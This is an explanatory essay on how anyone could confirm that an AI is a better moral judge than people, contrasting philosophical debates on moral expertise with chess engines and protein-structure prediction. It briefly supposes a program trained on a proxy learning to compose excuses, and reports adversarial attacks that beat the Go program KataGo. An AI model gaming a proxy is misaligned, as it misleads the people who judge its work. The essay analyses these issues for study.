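# Ethics without ground-truth feedback, compared with games and science

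## The problem of confirming a better judge

AI systems outperform people at chess, at predicting the shapes of proteins and at some kinds of medical diagnosis. People accept these claims because they were checked against something other than opinion, such as the result of a game, a laboratory measurement or what later happened to the patient. Ethics has no agreed check of that kind. Developers nonetheless train AI systems to make moral judgments, and a system might one day make them better than the people who built it, but it is unclear how anyone would find out. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of how a person who needs moral guidance could tell who is good at giving it, mostly with human experts in mind.

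Suppose a chess program recommends giving up a rook, and a panel of grandmasters calls the move a blunder. The program and the grandmasters can play on from that position as often as they like and count the results, which a spectator who barely knows the rules can follow.

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. That morning her brother, who has just lost his job, asks her to spend the day with him. The program advises breaking the promise, and a panel of ethicists advises keeping it. She breaks it. The friend hires a van and forgives her, and the brother cheers up. The ethicists can accept this and still think she did wrong, because they never predicted that the friend would stay angry. If she had kept the promise and her brother had coped well alone, that wouldn't have refuted the program's argument that his need looked more urgent. The two sides could take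 a vote, convene a bigger panel, or ask the woman again in ten years, but each of these would only add another opinion to those already in dispute.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer to a question, fixed by something other than the opinions of the judges being tested. *Feedback* is information that arrives after a judgment and bears on whether it was right. An *independent check* is a way to tell whether a judge is reliable without answering the judge's questions yourself. In weather forecasting, the rain is the ground truth, seeing whether it rains gives the forecaster feedback, and anyone who tallies the hits and misses has an independent check. But a question can have a ground truth without feedback. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, and nobody who guesses the number will ever find out whether they were right. Likewise, someone can believe that moral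 questions have correct answers and also that nobody has an independent check on who is getting them right.

Feedback can train a system by giving it something to correct itself against. It can also let outsiders grade the system, even if they are much worse at the task than the system is. A signal can be useful for training but nearly useless for grading. Anthropic, for example, trains its AI model Claude partly on a written "constitution" of values. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses written principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so that human feedback is not the only guide. This may work very well, but the model's conformity to a document gives an outsider little evidence about whether its verdict on the promise is correct.

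Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company says it wants Claude to be ethical in a way that "many humans across ethical traditions would recognize" as sensible. That is a reasonable target for a system about as good as those humans. But they cannot use it to confirm that a system is better than they are, since a system with better ethical judgment would presumably sometimes reach verdicts they didn't recognize as sensible.

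### The missing check

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, has done much to shape the current form of the grading problem. In *Sarah McGrath: Are there moral experts?*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she started with weather apps. If an app forecasts rain within thirty minutes, its owner can check by stepping outside, without knowing meteorology or consulting a second app. Cobblers may have rival theories of shoemaking, but their customers can find out whose shoes are comfortable and last. A person with a terrible sense of direction can still notice which friend gets everyone to the restaurant.

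McGrath then turned to two well-known philosophers. Peter Singer is a utilitarian, who holds (roughly) that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Christine Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant, who tested an act by asking whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. Singer and Korsgaard will sometimes give different answers. A listener who wants to know which of them is more reliable seems to have only their own moral judgment to go on, and that is the faculty in question.

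Laid out in steps, the argument goes something like this:

1. It makes sense to defer to a judge on a moral question only given some reason to think the judge is more reliable than oneself.
2. That reason has to come either from an independent check or from comparing the judge's answers with one's own.
3. Ethics has no independent check that is not itself a matter of serious dispute.
4. Comparing answers does not help where it matters. When the judge agrees with the listener, the listener learns nothing new, and when the judge disagrees, the listener's own view counts the disagreement as the judge's mistake.
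5. So even if some judges are much better than others, people are in no position to pick them out.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes McGrath's original wording from 2008, in which she calls for a check "not itself subject to significant controversy". The conclusion applies to the experts too, so on McGrath's view a person could *be* a moral expert and still have no adequate grounds for saying so. Leah Pierson raised an unpleasant corollary of step 4 in the interview. Someone with bad moral judgment who looks for a moral expert will tend to choose another person with bad moral judgment, because those are the people who agree with them.

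The working hypothesis of McGrath's *Moral Knowledge*, quoted in a review by Phillips (2020), is that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge. McGrath also thinks ethics gets some feedback. Unrest in a society, for instance, is some evidence of injustice. And if two people keep disagreeing, and one of them keeps coming round to the other's view after further thought, that person has reason to expect to do so again. McGrath calls the contrast with weather a difference of degree. Still, McGrath (2023) maintains that assessing other people's reliability on moral questions typically takes substantive moral reasoning of one's own.

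Sherman thinks the argument proves too much, and points to a concession that McGrath made in 2011. McGrath agreed that the abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was skewing their opponents' moral judgment. They could reasonably infer this without an independent check on the ethics of slavery, because financial interest distorts people's thinking about all sorts of things. Fallacies and false factual beliefs can discredit a judge in the same way.

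That seems right, and it gives outsiders a real way to find reasons to trust a judge less. But showing that a judge lacks the familiar faults doesn't confirm that the judge is good. An AI system has no shares in a plantation and does not get tired. That doesn't show that its moral judgments are better than a tired shareholder's, because its training could have introduced other distortions, ones that nobody has had two thousand years of practice in spotting.

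The philosopher Michael Cholbi reached a similar conclusion by considering the person seeking advice, and called the difficulty the *credentials problem*. Moral experts can assess another expert's advice but have little need of it. People who do need it lack the knowledge to tell whether it is correct, and therefore whether the adviser is an expert at all. Cholbi's later *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) separates two conditions an expert must meet to be useful to anyone. The *epistemic* condition is having considerably more moral knowledge than most people. The *testimonial* condition is that other people have good grounds for trusting what the expert tells them. Someone can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The worry about a machine is that it might be the better judge and still give advice that nobody has good grounds to take.

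An obvious reply is that physicists disagree about fundamentals (general relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together), and nobody concludes that physics has no experts. Cholbi responds to a version of this reply from the philosopher Dien Ho by arguing that the physicists' theories disagree but make the same predictions in the relevant cases. In ethics, the disagreement extends to particular cases. A person who consults a moral expert often wants to know what to "observe" in the first place, such as whether breaking *this* promise was wrong.

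One proposed way around the problem is to look at what happens to people who follow an adviser's advice. Sinhababu proposes another in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, which is to sort the psychological processes that produce beliefs, measure what proportion of each process's beliefs turn out true, and use that figure to estimate how likely its moral beliefs are to be true. If a process such as wishful thinking has a very poor record, that is a reason to distrust the moral beliefs it produces. But this method works only if the record carries over to moral beliefs. A way of thinking that does well on train timetables and tax law might do worse on promises, and anyone who tried to test whether it does would face the problem in step 3 again.

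### Whether wrongness leaves a trace

McGrath's argument assumes that nothing in ethics plays the role of the rain. The best-known attempt to explain why is Harman's (1977) *Ethics and observation*. Harman begins by conceding that people can test moral principles against cases. Take the principle that one should always choose five people alive and one dead over the reverse. It gives the right result for a doctor who can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others, but an appalling result for a doctor who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs. The principle therefore fails a test, but that test compares it with people's feelings about an imagined case. Harman asks whether moral principles can also be tested against the world.

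Harman also concedes that all observation depends on the observer's prior beliefs, in science as much as in ethics. A person who turns a corner and sees children setting fire to a cat sees that it is wrong without having to work it out. For Harman, scientific and moral observations differ in what is needed to explain them. A physicist watches a trail of vapour form in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks "There goes a proton." The best explanation of that thought includes an actual proton, which caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

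In the cat case, Harman argues, the observer's psychology does seem to be enough to explain the judgment. The children really are burning the cat, the observer has a certain moral sensibility, and the thought "That's wrong" follows. Adding that the act is in fact wrong doesn't seem to explain anything more. Harman considers whether ethics might be more like mathematics, since nobody perceives the number 12 either. But physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly, and they never seem to need moral principles such as "You ought to keep your promises" for those explanations.

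If Harman is right, a moral judgment is evidence only about whoever made it. When the program and the panel of ethicists disagree about the woman's promise, an onlooker learns how the program's training differed from the ethicists' upbringing but nothing about promises.

Nicholas Sturgeon replies, in an argument set out in a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, that moral facts explain many things. His test is that if a fact is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened without it. For the children's act not to have been wrong, they would have had to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and then the observer would not have judged it wrong. Similarly, Hitler presumably would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved. Sturgeon also argues that the anti-slavery movement in the United States would have grown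 more slowly if slavery had been a less terrible institution.

Harman's defenders can object that this changes the ordinary facts along with the moral ones. If the children burned the cat exactly as before, but burning cats were not wrong, the observer would still think it was wrong. Sturgeon grants this and points out that the same is true in physics. If the vapour trail were the same, but physicists' background theories were wildly mistaken and such trails did not indicate protons, the physicist would still "see" a proton. So ethics and physics either both pass this test or both fail it.

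This seems like a good answer to Harman, at least as an argument that ethics is in *special* trouble. But Sturgeon holds that the act's wrongness consists in its cruelty, much as being water consists in being H2O. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of course notes, points out that he then has to explain how people discover such identities, which "is not an easy thing to do". Everyone involved in the cat and Hitler cases already accepts the background assumption that links the ordinary facts to the moral verdict, whereas the program and the panel disagree about that link in the promise case. Physicists also rely on background assumptions, but when two of them disagree, they can usually find an instrument on which they expect different readings.

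### Knowing and showing

Timothy Williamson goes further than Sturgeon in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (2022). He argues that if there are any moral truths, people know some of them, in much the same ways that they know other things. A common objection is that people who believe slavery is wrong don't really know it, because they would have believed the opposite had they grown up in a slave-holding society. Williamson compares them to someone who believes the earth is round but would have believed it flat had they grown up among flat-earthers. Nobody thinks this person lacks knowledge. On the account he favours, knowledge depends on whether the belief could easily have been false in similar circumstances, and a society of flat-earthers is not similar.

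Williamson argues that people gain moral knowledge by recognizing wrongness, much as they recognize faces, giraffes and rudeness, and do not usually deduce it from a general principle. They tend to be surer that a particular poisoning was wrong than of any principle that would cover it, since simple principles have exceptions (poisoning Hitler in 1939, for example). Williamson also disputes Harman's account of what causes moral beliefs. If the physical details of the act had been slightly different, the observer would still have judged it wrong, so the belief may correlate more closely with the wrongness than with any precise physical description.

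If all of this is correct, people have moral knowledge, and a machine could perhaps have more. That would not yet show which judge has more. Williamson compares an expert chess player, who can sometimes simply see that a position is a win for Black, with a morally competent person, who can sometimes simply see that a kicking was wrong. A sceptic can test the chess player's judgement by making them finish the game, but there is no comparable test for the moral judgement.

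Williamson offers something like a track record. In Williamson's example, people consult a woman of wide experience about difficult conflicts, and her advice has generally led to outcomes that nearly everyone later regards as fair and reasonable. Williamson suggests it would not be crazy to think that she understands moral matters better than you do, and to follow her advice without second-guessing it. That sounds sensible, but "fair and reasonable" is a moral verdict, so her record consists of other people's moral opinions, collected later and perhaps when they are calmer. It is an open question how much better these are than opinions collected straight away.

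### What there is to be right about

How deep the difficulty goes depends on what moral truth is. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. On that view, the woman was either right or wrong to break her promise, one of the two sides has made a mistake, and a machine could be far better than any human at avoiding such mistakes. But realism doesn't help onlookers find out whether the machine is right. It also makes ordinary attitudes to moral experts seem odd, which McGrath (2011) presents as a formidable puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as asking a geographer where Tartu is. Yet most people find it peculiar if a man can see nothing wrong with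 eating meat himself but believes it is wrong solely because his wife told him so.

*Moral anti-realists* deny that there are such independent truths, but they disagree about what to put in their place. Some hold that moral truth is whatever people would conclude by reasoning correctly from their own commitments. Philosophers call many such views *constructivist*. Korsgaard's is one example, and the promise shows how the reasoning might go. If everybody broke promises whenever it was convenient, promises would carry no weight and nobody could make one, so a person cannot consistently will that everyone act that way. McGrath points out that people can carry out this sort of procedure well or badly, so some could be better at it than others. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* concludes that McGrath's puzzle applies to these constructivists as well as to realists. On such a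 view, a machine's moral judgment would be right or wrong, at least in principle, depending on a fact about people or about reasoning. One version treats morality as a fixed computation whose output nobody has yet worked out. But nobody has finished reflecting, so there is no completed answer to compare the machine's judgment with, and there may be more than one answer if people start from different commitments.

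Other anti-realists think there is no moral truth at all. Harman describes a moderate form of this view on which moral judgments express feelings or give instructions, so expecting them to explain observations is like expecting "Alas!" to explain them. In that case there is no ground truth about the promise. People could still check whether a machine is better informed than the panel or more consistent across cases, but on this view there might be nothing further to confirm.

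### Comparing checks

Nobody is about to settle which of these views is correct, but we can look at fields where people did confirm that a machine was the better judge, identify what confirmed it, and see how closely anything in ethics resembles that. Four questions help with this comparison.

1. *Is the check independent of the opinions it compares?* Rain does not depend on what forecasters think. A larger panel of ethicists fails on this count, although it may average out individual quirks.

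2. *Did the parties accept it in advance?* Chess players agree on what counts as a win before they sit down. If the program's designers announced afterwards that the friend's forgiveness had settled the matter, the ethicists could reply, quite fairly, that they had never agreed to any such thing.

3. *How many results does it give, and how soon?* A single success may be luck. A judge who gets 60 percent of yes-or-no questions right needs about 200 of them to have even a four-in-five chance of standing out from coin-flipping by the usual statistical standard. A weather app can supply that many forecasts within months. Someone who waits to see how a life turns out gets one result after several decades, by which time the developers will have replaced the system they wanted to test.

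4. *Does it measure the thing itself, or a proxy?* A proxy is something measurable that people score in place of what they want to know, and the two can come apart. Forgiveness has some connection with having acted well, because people tend to resent real wrongs. But friends also forgive charming people who treat them badly, and a program that learned from forgiveness alone might get very good at composing excuses.

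## Chess, where winning settles the question

The rules of chess determine who has won, so people could compare themselves with machines without having to understand how the machines chose their moves. It still took many games to establish which played better.

### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine, and it won a rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves. Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament rules.

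The score settled who had won the match, but it was weak evidence about who was the better player. Only three of the six games had a winner, and Deep Blue won two of those. If two equal players play three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two. Five years later another champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew a match 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. By 2014 it was clearer that programs were stronger. Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against the free program Stockfish. He had help from an older program in two games and an extra pawn in the other two, and lost each pair 1½–½.

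In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind matched its program AlphaZero against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Had the two been equally strong, the chance of AlphaZero taking all 28 decisive games would have been about one in 268 million. Critics could still object to the conditions, since AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and DeepMind kept its program private. Other programmers got round this by writing an open-source version, Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of a leading computer championship in 2019 and won again in 2020. Stockfish has won every final since, and its developers gave it a neural network of its own in August 2020. The developers of Stockfish released version 19 in September 2026. They report that it wins more than three times as many game pairs against version 18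 as it loses. (In a game pair, the two programs play the same opening twice and swap colours.)

Chess players summarise results like these with Elo ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A is 800 points ahead, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games A should score about 99 points, for example from 98 wins and two draws. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

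Nobody disputes that the top chess programs are stronger than the top humans, but the size of the gap is a guess. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), and Stockfish had about 3650 on a widely used computer list in November. The difference of about 850 points isn't a reliable measure of the gap, because ratings only compare players within a pool that play each other, and top humans and top programs hardly ever meet in rated games. Even the same program can have different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, each with a margin of error below ten points. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, could play level with the human champion while using a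 thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

Even among humans, a rating is a proxy for strength. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) recounts how Nakamura, who needed to play a minimum number of games to qualify for another event, gained nine points by winning all 11 games against players rated no higher than 2250. Under the rules of the time, the international federation counted any gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which understated how certain these wins were and gave Nakamura almost a point for each. The federation changed the rule, but nobody disputed that he had won the games.

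### How a result becomes a lesson

Early chess programs relied on human knowledge of what makes a position good. DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules. It started with random moves and within 24 hours had reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It learned by playing itself, roughly as follows:

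1. A neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each legal move, along with a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move.
2. A search looks ahead from the position, mostly along the moves the network favours, and usually arrives at better move probabilities than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. Call the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
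4. Every position in the game gets that result as its label, from the point of view of whoever was to move. Training adjusts the network to make (z − v)² smaller and to bring its move probabilities closer to the ones the search found.

The labels are crude: if a player makes a brilliant move but loses the game through a later mistake, the positions after the brilliant move are still labelled "loss". But over millions of games, good moves turn up in wins more often than bad moves do, and the errors tend to average out. As the network's estimates improve, so does the search, which then produces stronger games for the network to learn from.

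If DeepMind had instead trained the network only to copy grandmasters, training would have corrected it even when it preferred a better move than the grandmaster's. The difference would have counted as the network's error, much as McGrath's listener counts a judge's disagreement as the judge's mistake. Learning from results removes that limit, because a winning move is rewarded even if every grandmaster would reject it.

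AlphaZero rediscovered much of what grandmasters knew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. The same design learned three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### Strange moves, and what grandmasters learned from them

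In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, a Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, surprised Lee and the commentators with move 37. AlphaGo won, but a strong player can win despite a bad move. As with the rook sacrifice that the grandmasters called a blunder, a sceptic could test the move by having equally strong players continue from the position many times, half the time with AlphaGo's move and half with the one the commentators expected, and comparing the scores.

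Stockfish's developers test changes to the program in a similar way. Volunteers lend computer time, and the new version plays tens of thousands of games against an older one. The developers accept the change only if the results are statistically convincing, and the programmer who proposed it doesn't have to persuade anybody that the idea behind it is sound. By November 2026 this system had played more than 10.3 billion games.

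It is harder to get the understanding out. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players lacked. They collected positions in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position AlphaZero's search supplies the line it would play and several inferior lines. As the network processes the positions along a line, it produces long lists of internal numbers, and the researchers treated a *concept* as a direction in the space of those numbers. They looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values such that

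v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along an inferior one. Roughly, v picks out something that the good plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many vectors. To find the teachable ones, the researchers trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

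The researchers then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, whom the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), identifies as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Three grandmasters' scores out of 12 rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, and the other's rose from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. The combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

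In one puzzle a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move created a small weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. On other puzzles the grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

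The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, so the grandmasters' scores may have improved because the second batch of puzzles was easier, or because the first had primed them to look for odd moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured whether the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, not whether they went on to win more games. This is a reasonable shortcut in chess, because AlphaZero's results had already shown that its choices were worth agreeing with. A similar study of moral judgment would also show that people had learned to agree with the machine, but there would be no such results to show that its judgments were good.

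### Better than people, short of perfect

A player can beat everyone else and still be far from perfect. For positions with few pieces, databases called *endgame tablebases* give the exact result of perfect play. To build one, a program lists every legal arrangement of some set of pieces and marks those that are checkmate. It then marks each position from which a player can move to checkmate, then each position in which every move allows the opponent to do so, and keeps working backwards. Positions that never get a mark are draws. Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, or about 428 trillion positions. The eight-piece tables are unfinished. A game starts with 32 pieces, and nobody has proved what the result would be if both sides played perfectly from the start.

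A tablebase can grade any player's moves in the positions it covers. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses tablebases to find mistakes in human games, and contrasts them with ordinary chess programs, whose moves are strong but not guaranteed to be correct. Tablebases have shown that some endings experts thought were drawn are in fact wins. They have also revealed mistakes by champion programs such as Stockfish, which lost the final of a computer cup in 2019 after blundering in a seven-piece position that the tables list as a draw.

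When more pieces are on the board, a forced checkmate still provides an exact answer, because anyone with enough patience can check every legal reply. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela Chess Zero missed a five-move forced checkmate. *Chess AI* (2021) examines a composed puzzle in which Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate, and 92.5 percent of those positions followed from a single unproductive move.

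You can sometimes expose an error without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes tests of this kind for the chess program Leela. One test compares Leela's evaluations of a position before and after the board is rotated or reflected, using positions without pawns or castling, where this doesn't change the correct evaluation. If the evaluations differ substantially, at least one is wrong. Passing the test doesn't show that they are right, since Leela could make the same error in every orientation.

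### Beaten by a bad player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found surprising failures in a superhuman Go player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. Their programs won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. In the best-known attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it before KataGo responds to the danger. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had not trained against. Human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

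A 97 percent win rate makes the attacker about 600 points stronger than KataGo under the Elo formula, which is absurd for a program that plays Go badly. The error comes from treating strength as one quantity, which implies that whoever beats the best player must be better still. KataGo was far better than people against ordinary opponents. But it had learned mainly from games against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot doesn't exploit it.

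If Go had no agreed winner, most people watching KataGo ignore a threat to a large group of stones would have assumed, sensibly given its record, that it had a deeper plan. Its lost games showed that the amateurs' worry was correct. A moral adviser with an excellent general record could have a similar blind spot, and the people who noticed it would struggle to convince anyone that the mistake wasn't their own.

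KataGo's developer trained it on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions in February 2024, and another attacker then won 56 percent of games against the May version, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. The researchers also found a different kind of attack, which lures KataGo into giving away two stones. They concluded that the extra training makes attacks harder and may narrow their range, but has not removed the original weakness.

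## Protein structures, where experiments check predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can usually read the sequence of amino acids easily from a gene, but measuring the shape can take months or years. In the 1960s, they found that some proteins refold by themselves after being unfolded, which suggested that the sequence determines the shape. If so, a good enough program should be able to predict the shape from the sequence.

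AlphaZero could generate its own training games by playing against itself, but a program can't discover a protein's shape that way. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured and placed in a public archive.

### Predictions before answers

A public archive is good for training and bad for grading. A programmer can keep adjusting a program until it reproduces the known structures, then find that it fails on new ones. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to test programs on structures that nobody has published. It runs every two years, roughly as follows:

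1. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures that they expect to make public soon.
2. The organisers release the amino-acid sequences, and research groups submit their predicted structures, called models, before a deadline.
3. Independent assessors compare the models with the measured structures.

According to CASP (2026), assessors can't compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. Assessors have traditionally seen a number for each group instead of its name. They can introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's to show what difference the change made. At CASP16, in 2024, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 models for over 150 targets.

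The best-known measure is GDT_TS. A computer lays the model over the measured structure and works out what percentage of the amino acids (called *residues* once they are in the chain) are within 1 ångström of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The computer does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and the score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

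Suppose a model puts 60 percent of residues within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and 98 percent within 8. Its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98)/4 = 82. The remaining 2 percent could be 9 or 90 ångströms away without changing the score.

GDT_TS is a proxy, like an Elo rating. It uses one atom per residue, so it ignores most of the detail that a chemist designing a drug would care about. It can also be too harsh. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, a model that gets both parts right can still lose many points for getting the angle between them wrong. Assessors therefore often score the compact parts, called *domains*, separately.

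### AlphaFold 2 and what came after

CASP ranks groups across easy and hard targets by converting scores into z-scores, as its *TS Analysis* of the 2024 round shows. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model scores above the average entry. If the average for a target is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, a model that scores 80 has a z-score of (80 − 50)/15 = 2. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in an earlier round, the organisers dropped very poor models and recalculated the z-scores, then replaced negative ones with zero so that groups wouldn't lose too much by trying something unusual.

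At CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a total z-score of 244. The runner-up, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had a little over 90. Many of the groups AlphaFold 2 beat were made up of specialists who could adjust their programs' output by hand.

Z-scores, like Elo ratings, only compare entrants with one another, whereas GDT_TS measures how closely a prediction matches the experimental structure. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4, and Moult had informally treated about 90 as comparable with experiment. Its median in the hardest category was 87. The best groups had scored around 40 in that category for a decade, until the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. Over the best-fitting 95 percent of each protein, AlphaFold 2's median error was about 1 ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's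 was 2.8. The Decoder's *CASP15* reports that AlphaFold 2 matched experimental accuracy on 70 of the nearly 100 sequences.

DeepMind had entered as group 427. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, later said that he and most other people had guessed who it was. The anonymity had failed because the models were so good. This mattered less than it would in an essay competition, because anyone can recompute the distances between atoms, whatever they think of DeepMind.

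Other groups soon built AlphaFold 2 into their own methods. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem of finding a single domain's overall shape "nearly solved" by 2024, because for every target at least some entrants found the right fold. Progress since the previous round had been very slight, partly because little was left to gain. Irregular stretches of chain remained difficult, as did proteins that change shape when they attach to a partner.

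*Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) reports much more room for improvement in other areas. Programs still did poorly on antibodies attached to their targets. They could often predict where a small drug-like molecule sits on a protein, but their predictions of how tightly it binds were "totally unreliable". Predictions for RNA and DNA relied heavily on known similar structures. Someone with only a general impression that AI had "solved" biological structure would have missed these weaknesses. CASP's organisers used the failures to choose what to test next, and gave antibodies and other immune complexes their own category in CASP17.

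The first CASP17 results came out on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidate structures. The news came from the supercomputer centre itself, and the rankings don't show whether the prediction of immune complexes is still weak.

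### When the measurement is wrong

CASP treats the experimental structure as the correct answer, but experimenters make mistakes too. In 2006 Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute, retracted five papers, the first from 2001, because his laboratory's software had swapped two columns of data and inverted the maps from which his team built its structures. The error came to light after a group in Zurich measured a related protein and got a structure that clearly didn't match Chang's.

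An experimental structure is a model that researchers fit to data. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record a pattern of spots. The brightness of the spots gives them half of what they need to reconstruct the protein, but the recording loses the other half, the *phases* of the waves. One remedy is to take approximate phases from a model that is already close to the right shape, then improve the model until it accounts for the spots.

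Lupas's laboratory had spent about ten years on a membrane protein from a microbe. The lab had X-ray data but couldn't turn them into a structure. Some people at CASP14 wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, and this protein made a good test because there was no finished structure that DeepMind could have seen. Starting from AlphaFold 2's model, Lupas's team solved the structure in about half an hour. CASP's organisers gave AlphaFold 2 models to the experimenters behind seven unsolved targets in all, and the models helped to solve four of them. The experimenters also used one model to improve a structure they had already solved.

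This might look circular. If researchers use a prediction to interpret their data, they could end up "confirming" the prediction, and a map made with phases from a wrong model does tend to resemble that model. Crystallographers guard against this by setting aside some of the spots, typically 5 to 10 percent, and never using them to improve the model. They then calculate how badly the finished model predicts those spots:

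R-free = Σ |observed − calculated| / Σ observed

The sums run over the strengths of the waves behind the held-out spots. Atoms placed at random give a value of about 0.59, while a good structure often gives 0.2 to 0.25. A wrong prediction can bias the map, but it is very unlikely to match hundreds of spots it wasn't fitted to.

AlphaFold 2's predictions also differed from some finished structures. For one CASP14 target, a protein from a cyanobacterium, no entry scored above 47 against the official structure. Experimenters had determined that structure by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives information about which atoms are close together in a dissolved protein. When researchers went back to the NMR data, they found that AlphaFold 2's model fitted the data better than the official structure did, and they used the model to guide a corrected analysis. For another NMR target, researchers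 found from the data that the protein moves a great deal, so no single shape could fully describe it.

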